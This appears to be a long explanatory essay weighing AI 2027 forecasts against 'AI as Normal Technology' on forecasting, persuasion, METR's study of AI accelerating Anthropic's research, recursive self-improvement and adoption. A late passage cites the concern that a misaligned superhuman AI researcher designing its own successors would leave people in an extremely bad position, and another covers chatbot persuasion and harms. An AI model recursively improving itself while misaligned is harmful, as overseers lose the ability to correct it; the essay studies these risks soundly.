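Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning an election. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster says 70 percent and can expect a score of

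0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

Someone who says 60 percent can expect a score of 0.22, while the perfect forecaster can expect 0.21. No amount of computing power could improve the first forecaster's expected score by more than 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor think that trained people are already about this close to the limit in some important areas.

AI as Normal Technology predicts that AI will not meaningfully beat trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

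Alexander agreed that irreducible error exists but saw no reason why it should begin exactly where humans stop. He argued that there is no single human level, since the best forecaster in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million. Human forecasting has also kept improving. Someone looking for the ceiling in 1980 would have pointed to professional pundits, in 2010 to individual superforecasters (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified), and by 2020 to teams of superforecasters. Evolution on the African savanna did not select for accurate election forecasts, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if it had produced the best possible forecasters. Alexander granted that forecasting was a well-chosen example and that its limit might even lie at the present human level, but he thought the essay had given little evidence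 for this.

The savanna argument baffled Narayanan and Kapoor, because their essay has a section called "Human Ability Is Not Constrained by Biology". They count the tools people have learned to use as part of human ability. The limit on forecasting accuracy is not fixed, since better polling lowers the remaining error and AI may help train better forecasters. They predict only that AI will not outperform people at forecasting by as much as it does at chess. They think trained teams with fairly simple tools can extract almost everything the available data offer, and that more computation will add little.

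This answers the point about the savanna, but it makes the prediction almost impossible to refute. If a human team may use any tool, it can copy the best AI forecaster's answer, and AI can never do much better than the team. The essay's original wording allows only simple automated tools, which avoids this problem. A fair test should therefore compare AI with people who have spreadsheets and polling averages but no AI forecaster.

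A reader who commented on Alexander's post at the AI Futures Project pointed out that athletes keep breaking records, but by smaller and smaller margins, so a history of steady improvement can be quite consistent with a ceiling. Alexander needs a reason to think AI's improvement in forecasting will be different.

### AI forecasters against people

Metaculus runs the closest thing to a direct test. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 AI bots forecast 297 questions on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to elections. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so the bots could not copy them. It then combined the professionals' forecasts into one "team" forecast, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten best bots. On 1 December, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported the results of the next tournament. In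 the table, a negative score means the professionals did better, and zero would mean a tie.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score against professionals | Statistically clear win for professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

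The bots showed no clear improvement for a year and then almost caught up with the professionals. In spring, the professionals did better on 64 percent of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Individually, the professionals still do better. They took the top four places in summer, but only six of the top ten, down from nine in spring.

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, shows a similar rise. In 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which pointed to parity in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly ahead of that projection, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several AI systems statistically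 indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-platform questions, which often require judgement about one-off events.

The human scores on ForecastBench date from 2024, however, so the institute has to extrapolate them to newer questions. It acknowledges that this becomes less reliable over time, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that those in the 2024 round had worked largely alone and had hardly updated their forecasts, although teams consistently beat individuals. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about teams, and ForecastBench did not test one. Metaculus has newer human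 forecasts, but a median of ten forecasts may also miss some of what people gain by discussing a question.

Good Judgment's other objection is that AI may be copying market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked all 527 forecasters on ForecastBench in August and found none that clearly beat the market price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. This is roughly what one would expect if market prices were already near the limit of what anyone can predict, but also if forecasters stayed close to a price they could see, so it does little to settle the argument about that limit.

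Some forecasters have changed their minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that language models were close to matching the best humans on social and political questions, a year after writing that they could not compete. He works with Preseen, an AI forecasting company, but results from a public competition also support his view. On 20 August a bot led the summer Metaculus Cup, and AI held five of the top ten places. He said he changed his view partly because models could now solve important open problems in mathematics. That is some evidence against the broader claim that AI will far surpass people in relatively few cognitive tasks. It is weaker evidence against the prediction about forecasting, because predicting an election involves irreducible error that proving a theorem does not.

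In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander reported meeting a founder whose AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. The AI could have done this without forecasting better than the best people, because it can look for mistakes in hundreds of markets a week, while a person might need hours for one. Alexander thought the best humans and the best bots were too close to rank, with bots perhaps slightly ahead in finance and humans slightly ahead elsewhere.

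The forecasting prediction has not been refuted as of December 2026, but only because the difficult part of the test has just begun. Both sides could expect AI to catch up with people, but they disagree about what happens next. Alexander wrote that if AI now levels off at forecasting, Narayanan and Kapoor may also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If it keeps improving, he thinks people should expect the same in other skills. He expected a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance, and two tournaments with results near zero cannot show whether progress has stopped.

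### Persuasion

The evidence on the persuasion prediction is much weaker on both sides. In a controlled experiment published in 2025, GPT-4 won most one-on-one debates against people when it could tailor its arguments to its opponent. But people risk nothing by changing their opinion in a debate, so the experiment did not test whether AI can get them to act against their own interests.

Critics also point to suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, including that of a 14-year-old. These are the most serious examples of harm, but they don't show how much the chatbot contributed, or whether AI is more dangerous in this way than a skilled human manipulator. To compare the two directly, researchers would need to have people and AI systems try to talk volunteers into doing something that would really hurt them, which no ethics committee should approve. Researchers may therefore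 have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether AI is better than human criminals at running scams.

### What would change their minds

Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra had the most useful discussion of the key disagreements in Asterisk in April 2025. They tried to name observations that would favour one view over the other. Cotra was then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined METR.

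Narayanan said that skills learned in games or simulations carrying over to open-ended tasks would be strong evidence against his view. A reliable agent for shopping or planning a wedding would be "super convincing", even if it was too slow and expensive to sell, because he expected the cost to fall quickly. He would also change his view substantially if a general personal assistant that could send emails and book flights worked out of the box by 2026. His team had measured only a modest rise in reliability by July 2026.

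Cotra then asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside the AI companies and finding that their staff were rapidly handing over broad responsibilities to AI, including leading teams and moving significant amounts of money. He said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change his views. Although his theory puts the main limits outside the companies, he seems to accept that fast adoption in one place could matter a great deal. He also supported rules that would make companies disclose it.

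Cotra named fewer conditions, but her worry depends on a particular path, in which companies use AI almost entirely to speed up research, put little effort into products, and end up with a system that learns new jobs from very few examples. She would be more optimistic if AI needed billions of data points for each job, because harms would appear first in small forms and people would have many chances to respond. When Narayanan described a world in which AI gradually took over the running of companies, she replied that he was asking when AI would have changed every occupation, which depends on the slowest adopters, while she was asking where the first explosive consequence would occur, which depends on the fastest.

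They came closest to agreeing when Cotra asked what Narayanan would do if a trial showed that AI could talk random high school students through making smallpox. He said he would prefer tighter checks on the materials needed to make it, but he could imagine "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was strong and a pause would keep the ability from attackers.

Cotra has since revised her own forecast. In January 2026 she predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in March, she wrote that this already looked much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, each of which would take a person more than eight hours. She now guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.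 METR's November figure of up to 27 hours suggests that her January forecast was too low, but her March forecast may prove too high.

She had misjudged how fast AI was improving at software, and Narayanan could accept the correction without changing his conclusion. In the same post she speculated that long projects may mostly be collections of shorter tasks, which would matter more to him. If so, AI that could reliably do two weeks of work might manage projects of any size by dividing them up. She doubted this would fully work, because people on a big project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing up a six-month project well might take two months. But if it worked even for AI research, an AI company could automate a large part of its own work without waiting for anyone outside to adopt the technology.

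## Is AI speeding up AI research, and would that lead to superintelligence?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use AI to do part of their AI research. People who cite this as support for AI 2027 often treat three questions as one: whether AI already makes research faster, whether it will eventually do all of the research, and whether full automation would lead to superintelligence. A company could double its pace with AI tools and still need people to decide what to study. It could also automate every researcher's job and still be held back by something extra researchers can't supply, such as more computers or data from hospitals.

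### The feedback loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a three-stage loop. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort (which also includes computing power for experiments), and more effort produces better AI.

Progress won't necessarily accelerate when AI helps build better AI. Each improvement takes more effort than the last as the easy ideas run out, so progress speeds up only if AI adds research effort faster than the work gets harder. Davidson asks whether progress would accelerate with compute held fixed, because a company that keeps buying more computers could speed up even if AI did none of the research.

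Suppose each step up in AI ability takes twice as much research effort as the one before, and the first step takes a year. If each step also triples the available effort, progress accelerates, with the next step taking eight months and the one after that a little over five. If each step raises the available effort by only half, progress slows, with the next step taking 16 months and the one after that 21. AI helps in both cases, because the next step would have taken two years without it.

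Experiments are the most obvious weak point. If AI makes 80 percent of the work on a project ten times faster but leaves the other 20 percent, such as waiting for training runs, as slow as before, a project that used to take 100 days takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is about 3.6 times faster. If AI then becomes ten times faster again at the same 80 percent, the project takes 20.8 days. The total speed-up rises only to about 4.8, and it can never pass 5 because the remaining work still takes 20 days. A loop can therefore accelerate at first and fade later, even while AI keeps getting better. Choosing better experiments would help, as Kokotajlo and Lifland argue.

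The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he estimated in September that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to do so. He argued that companies already need exponentially more resources to keep up their pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He also wrote that he could be wrong and that everyone needed better data, some of which METR published less than six weeks later.

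### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. The access was unusual, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, pointed out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

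METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval does not account for uncertainty about the method itself. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. METR said this gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Based on all the evidence it had seen, METR estimated a speed-up of about two, but said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

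Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that including unreleased models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The internal scores also make it much harder to believe that Anthropic made one large jump, with Claude Mythos, and then carried on at its old pace, which someone could argue from the public models alone.

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as fast as a year earlier. This slightly overstates the evidence, which concerns well-specified tasks. METR was unsure how closely its index tracks real-world abilities. Anthropic's models also get near-perfect scores on a growing number of benchmarks, which makes further progress harder to measure.

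METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the findings, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. However, Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.

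Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Mowshowitz took the redactions to mean that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That may be true, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

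METR's independence had limits too. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that it might lose future access to companies by criticising the redactions.

Anthropic's public statements had been more reassuring than its private ones. In August, it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic called it plausible that the speed-up had exceeded a factor of 2. Its central estimate was just below 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading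 indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress, plausibly due to AI, as a sign of dramatic acceleration. Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this condition. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

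### How much faster would researchers have to be?

To double the overall pace of AI progress, AI has to make researchers much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through both training compute and better methods. Anthropic's training compute was not growing faster than before, so better methods had to supply all of the extra progress. If the two used to contribute equally, methods now have to advance three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2), though Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times.

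Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra used a simple model in which labour and compute matter equally, so research output grows with the square root of labour when experiment compute stays on its old trend. Doubling output then takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. She raised the nine to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster, and labour has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

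Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day that passes outside. This would help more than giving every researcher nine assistants, who would get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speed-up "serial labor acceleration". A value of 4 means that a company's AI is as useful to it as having technical staff who worked four times as fast, including in meetings, but had no AI.

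In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the latest model sped up their own work, and put the speedup at about 12 times. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, and other attempts to measure the effect gave much lower figures.

| Measure | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff on their own work, October 2026 | 12 |
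| Cotra's estimate of the researcher speed-up needed to double progress | About 10 |
| Kwa's inference from the amount of code Anthropic produces, second quarter of 2026 | More than 2 |
| METR's survey on the value of people's work, spring 2026 | 1.4–2 |
| Tadepalli's conversion of an OpenAI staff survey | 1.3 |

One argument that AI is speeding up research is based on how much code engineers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that engineers were contributing eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code without measuring their quality. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argued that standard economic models would still imply that researchers were working more than twice as fast if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. In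 the spring survey, METR (2026) found that people reported a threefold gain in speed but at most a twofold gain in the value of their work.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, found the high figures implausible. He had at first largely endorsed METR's findings and showed that a sevenfold speed-up for researchers would be enough to explain them. He then calculated that if the speed-up were that large, Anthropic would rather fire 98 percent of its researchers, or lose 91 percent of its compute for experiments, than give up its best AI. He doubted that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either trade.

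OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind. The median respondent would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its headcount, to use the best current models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculated that this implies a speed-up of only about 1.3 times for researchers and 1.10 to 1.12 times for progress as a whole. People probably answer more carefully when they have to name what they would give up. But the question compares new models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed. Tadepalli expected the true effect to be somewhat larger.

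Tadepalli also thought that faster growth in the compute for experiments could explain some of Anthropic's progress. METR had ruled out faster growth only in the compute for training models. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computers. In the Redwood Research model, doubling the growth rate of experiment compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helped no more than before. Tadepalli therefore expected experiment compute to matter about as much as AI. This is a good argument about what Anthropic had reason to do, but he had no figures showing what the company did. METR may have seen such figures, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit.

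### The AI 2027 authors' new forecast

Five days after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it earliest, had given it only a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

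The group relied more on METR's study than on anything else for its new forecast, and estimated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's figures give about the same number. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI alone gives a speed-up of 1.72. The same calculation gives 1.24 if the total speed-up is 1.3, and 2.6 if it is 3. The 1.7 figure therefore has all the uncertainty of METR's estimate and also depends on a guess about how much of the speed-up AI caused.

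The effect is also larger than the 1.7 suggests, because the progress multiplier in AI 2027 covers only better methods, while the 1.7 applies to all progress. If better methods normally contribute half of progress, they must be advancing 2.4 times as fast as they would without AI (0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7). In AI 2027, OpenBrain doesn't reach a multiplier of 2 to 3 until January 2027. By the group's own estimate, Anthropic was five months ahead of the story in November, although in August the group had judged that events were moving at about three quarters of the story's speed.

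The group then estimated the date in several ways:

| Method | Arrival of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff members' estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
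| Use Davidson's simplified model of the feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The earliest date comes from the group's main model, which produces thousands of possible futures. The group kept those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. In a typical one, AI already has the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the date moved later, because growth between May and November was slower than in most of the futures selected on the November figure alone.

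This procedure relies heavily on a part of the model that nobody had much reason to trust. In August, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November. An observation that unlikely could mean that the world is on one of the model's fast paths, or that the model is wrong and its fast paths are a poor guide to what happens next. The group looked for the model's mistake but reached no firm conclusion. It published quickly because of the urgency and warned of possible errors, though it thought they were very unlikely to change the main result.

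The other methods agree with one another partly because they share inputs. Most of them extend recent trends at Anthropic, and Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year only if the loop accelerates without more compute, which is the point in dispute. But the forecast doesn't depend entirely on that assumption, because extending the recent trend without further acceleration still puts the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Anyone who rejects that date has to think that the trend will slow, that METR measured it wrongly, or that it reflects something other than the ability to do research.

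### Can AI carry out a research project?

METR's index consists of tasks with clear answers, which research often lacks. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using what they call shadow evaluations. They gave an AI agent the central question of a good unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

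They did this with two papers written for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other about detecting when the data in a table has drifted from what a model was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of AI use, graphics processors for experiments and full access to the web for each paper.

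The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators whom the researchers surveyed beforehand had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

The agents began with ideas much like those of the human authors, but gave up on them after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting drift, which failed, and concluded that no signal inside the model would work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. Their AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen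 rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again.

These are failures of research taste, the skill that AI 2027's takeoff mostly depends on. When the researchers repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped run the study, also have a public stake in the answer, although the team released its reviews and most of its records for others to check. If AI reviewers can reliably recognise bad research, developers might use them to train AI to do better research. The study could not show whether AI reviewers can do this, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would have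 looked just as accurate.

AI agents do much better on tasks where a computer can score the result. In experiments that Kirgis and colleagues cite, agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones. But an agent can't choose good hypotheses or recognise that an approach has failed just by raising a score step by step.

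This is consistent with METR, which also found that AI could not yet do the most important research on its own. People at Anthropic can choose the questions, notice when an approach has failed and leave the engineering to AI. That could make research much faster now, even though full automation requires a skill that the agents of July 2026 lacked. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from improving scores on known metrics, AI's poor research taste may hold automation back less than these tests suggest.

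### Evidence from OpenAI and Google

In November, Naam compared the forecasts with data that companies have begun to publish on how AI performs in their own work. The ratios between the two were already large for individual models, and they were growing. For 1 September, an estimate on METR's scale gave the best AI a time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success. OpenAI's internal figure was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's was about nine minutes, or 177 times shorter. OpenAI's internal horizon had also grown far more slowly since June than AI 2027 predicts.

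This is strong evidence that benchmark horizons exaggerate what an agent can do alone in a real research group, but weaker evidence about how much agents speed up research. An agent that fails at one in five 12-minute tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time if the researcher can quickly see which ones failed. Naam used little data from Anthropic because the company had not published comparable figures, and he considered the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead. He thought that if it was, withholding the evidence was irresponsible.

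Google DeepMind's account of its own progress is harder to interpret. In October, Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that the company had found no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal index of capabilities had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains.

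The two statements may be compatible. If research is getting harder, AI could be doing a lot of useful work while only keeping progress at its old rate, as Naam suggested in September. Companies also use "recursive self-improvement" loosely in interviews, and may mean only that one model helps build the next. The October figures deserve more weight than Kavukcuoglu's interview remark because they measure the pace of progress.

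Six months earlier, Google's public models had been far behind those of Anthropic and OpenAI, but by late November they were roughly level. Tadepalli also argued that if better internal AI were the main source of progress, a company with weaker models should have fallen further behind. This is evidence against the kind of race in AI 2027, where a small lead tends to grow, but it is weak evidence because Google could have caught up by using more of its enormous computing resources. Tadepalli accepts that Google's internal models are probably still behind.

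### Would full automation be enough?

After revisiting his three stages in light of METR's results, Davidson now thinks better AI adds much more research labour than he had believed. He changed his mind only slightly about whether extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute. Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace if researchers achieved almost nothing without faster growth in compute, so the most extreme version of the bottleneck looks wrong. But compute might still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. In the earlier example, the ceiling of 5 would have little noticeable effect on a company running at twice its old speed.

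The value of some methods may also be visible only in very large training runs, in which case researchers would have to wait for bigger computers to discover them. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

The last stage, in which effort turns into better AI, poses a problem for people who doubt that AI caused Anthropic's acceleration. If AI added little labour, and neither hiring nor experiment compute grew unusually fast, then the same effort must have started producing more progress, which would also make the loop stronger. Tadepalli avoids this problem because he thinks experiment compute did grow unusually fast. Overall, Davidson moved towards expecting an intelligence explosion, but he thinks it "could still go either way" and is less confident than AI 2027.

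Anthropic estimates, using ratings from its own models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The forecaster Benjamin Todd extrapolated from these figures to something close to full automation by the end of 2027. In a September 2026 note, Narayanan argued that delegating tasks to AI is not self-improvement. A research group can hand over every task on its list and still depend on people to write the list. People may also keep adding to it, so the share that AI leads could rise without approaching the point where people are no longer needed.

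Narayanan and Kapoor have described a "production–progress paradox" in science as a whole. Scientists publish far more papers than they used to, but knowledge doesn't seem to be advancing proportionally faster. AI could make this worse by producing more papers and code without speeding up the difficult parts of research.

The paradox is a good reason to ignore Anthropic's eightfold increase in code. It works less well against METR, which measured the models' ability, not the researchers' output. Applying it to Anthropic requires arguing that higher benchmark scores are themselves mostly production, with little real progress behind them. That is possible, given the gap between benchmarks and internal work at OpenAI and Google, but it needs separate evidence.

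The more basic objection is that an automated AI researcher may not be able to learn everything it needs from AI research. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that beats top experts at everything as one more milestone for AI research to reach. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress usually deny this. They think the step depends on data from other fields, and METR's study has no bearing on whether they are right. An AI researcher can test a new training method on the company's own computers by the end of the day, but to become better than the best cancer doctors, its successor might need to know how patients fare under treatments that take years.

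AI 2027 treats the step to superintelligence as difficult. Its takeoff forecast allows 95 years of human research for the last part, then divides that by a very large multiplier. This helps only if research is what's missing. If what's missing is five years of results from patients, a thousand times more researchers will still have to wait for them, unless they find a way to do without.

An automated researcher might find ways to need less new data from the outside world. It would presumably work on data efficiency, which Alexander expects to keep improving, and it could also build better simulations or get more out of existing medical records. How much this would help is unknown and probably differs between fields, since mathematics and programming need almost no outside data while medicine and politics need a great deal. Fully automating AI research might therefore produce AI that is far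 beyond people in some fields and only very good in others, at least for a while.

That would not meet the definition of superintelligence, but the main worry behind AI 2027 would remain. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to design its successors would put people in an extremely bad position. The danger they describe starts inside the company, before anyone needs the AI to understand cancer. Narayanan finds the same facts more reassuring. In his July keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology, he said that people should take recursive self-improvement seriously, but that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. External bottlenecks are much better evidence for his claim about jobs than against Lifland and colleagues' concern about safety.

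AI itself could still advance quickly even if other fields start slowly. Davidson expects automated research to make AI progress much faster even if the feedback loop never accelerates. In the example with the ceiling of 5, a company would still do in one year the research that used to take it five.

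## How fast is AI spreading through work and institutions?

In July 2025 Scott Alexander wrote that AI appeared to be the fastest-spreading technology ever. Three months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it might be spreading much more slowly than the personal computer did. They were discussing the same survey, in which adoption looks very fast if measured by the number of users but slow if measured by hours of use. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults said they used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code), but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

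### Users, hours and reorganised work

Adoption can mean that people have access to a tool, that they use it at all, that they use it for much of their working time, or that their employer has reorganised the work around it. In the United States in spring 2026, the picture changed a great deal from one measure to the next:

| Measure | United States, spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Access | Almost anyone with an internet connection |
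| Any use, at work or at home | 62% of individuals |
| Use for work in the past week | 39.2% of employed adults |
| Working hours in which people use AI | 6.3% |
| Working hours people say AI saves them | 2.2% |
| Work reorganised around AI | No comparable figure |

The figure for any use is from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, which adds that only about a quarter of users use AI every day. The figures for work are from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses a quarterly survey by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. These figures imply that someone who uses AI at work in a given week uses it for a little over six hours out of 40 and saves about two hours. The time saved is a rough number because people estimate it themselves.

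In the same series, the share of working hours in which people use AI rose from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If the share keeps growing by the same percentage each year, it will reach 50 percent by the end of 2034. If it grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach 50 percent in about 2061. Less than two years of data cannot show which projection is right, so more data has not settled the argument, and each side can extend the trend as its theory suggests.

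The latest figure is not comparable with the one in "AI as Normal Technology". For the quarter the essay covers, the survey series gives 4.1 percent and the essay gives 0.5 to 3.5 percent, so the two were calculated differently, and combining them would exaggerate the growth.

### Hospitals, courts and chatbots

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at adoption where mistakes do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 ways organisations use statistics to predict what a person will do, such as commit another crime or mistreat a child. Most still used simple, decades-old methods. More complex models are harder to understand, so nobody can be sure that testing has covered every situation in which they will be used.

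The main example AI as Normal Technology gives here is a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. The model relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help find patients whose sepsis nobody has noticed.

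Alexander, who is a doctor, replied for the AI Futures Project that these tools were relics of the 2010s. A hospital had to buy such a system, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can ask a chatbot a question without involving the hospital. He cited a study from about 2024 in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. He said that he and a growing number of colleagues typed treatment plans into a chatbot and asked whether they had missed anything. A 2024 study found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19 to 79 percent in a year, though the public mostly heard about this use when a lawyer cited a case that the AI had made up.

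Narayanan and Kapoor answered in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion". They argued that diffusion depends on how many people use a new ability, for how long and for what, not on how many could use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason step by step, fewer than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. The American Medical Association reported that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor considered this use sensible because even unreliable AI can catch mistakes.

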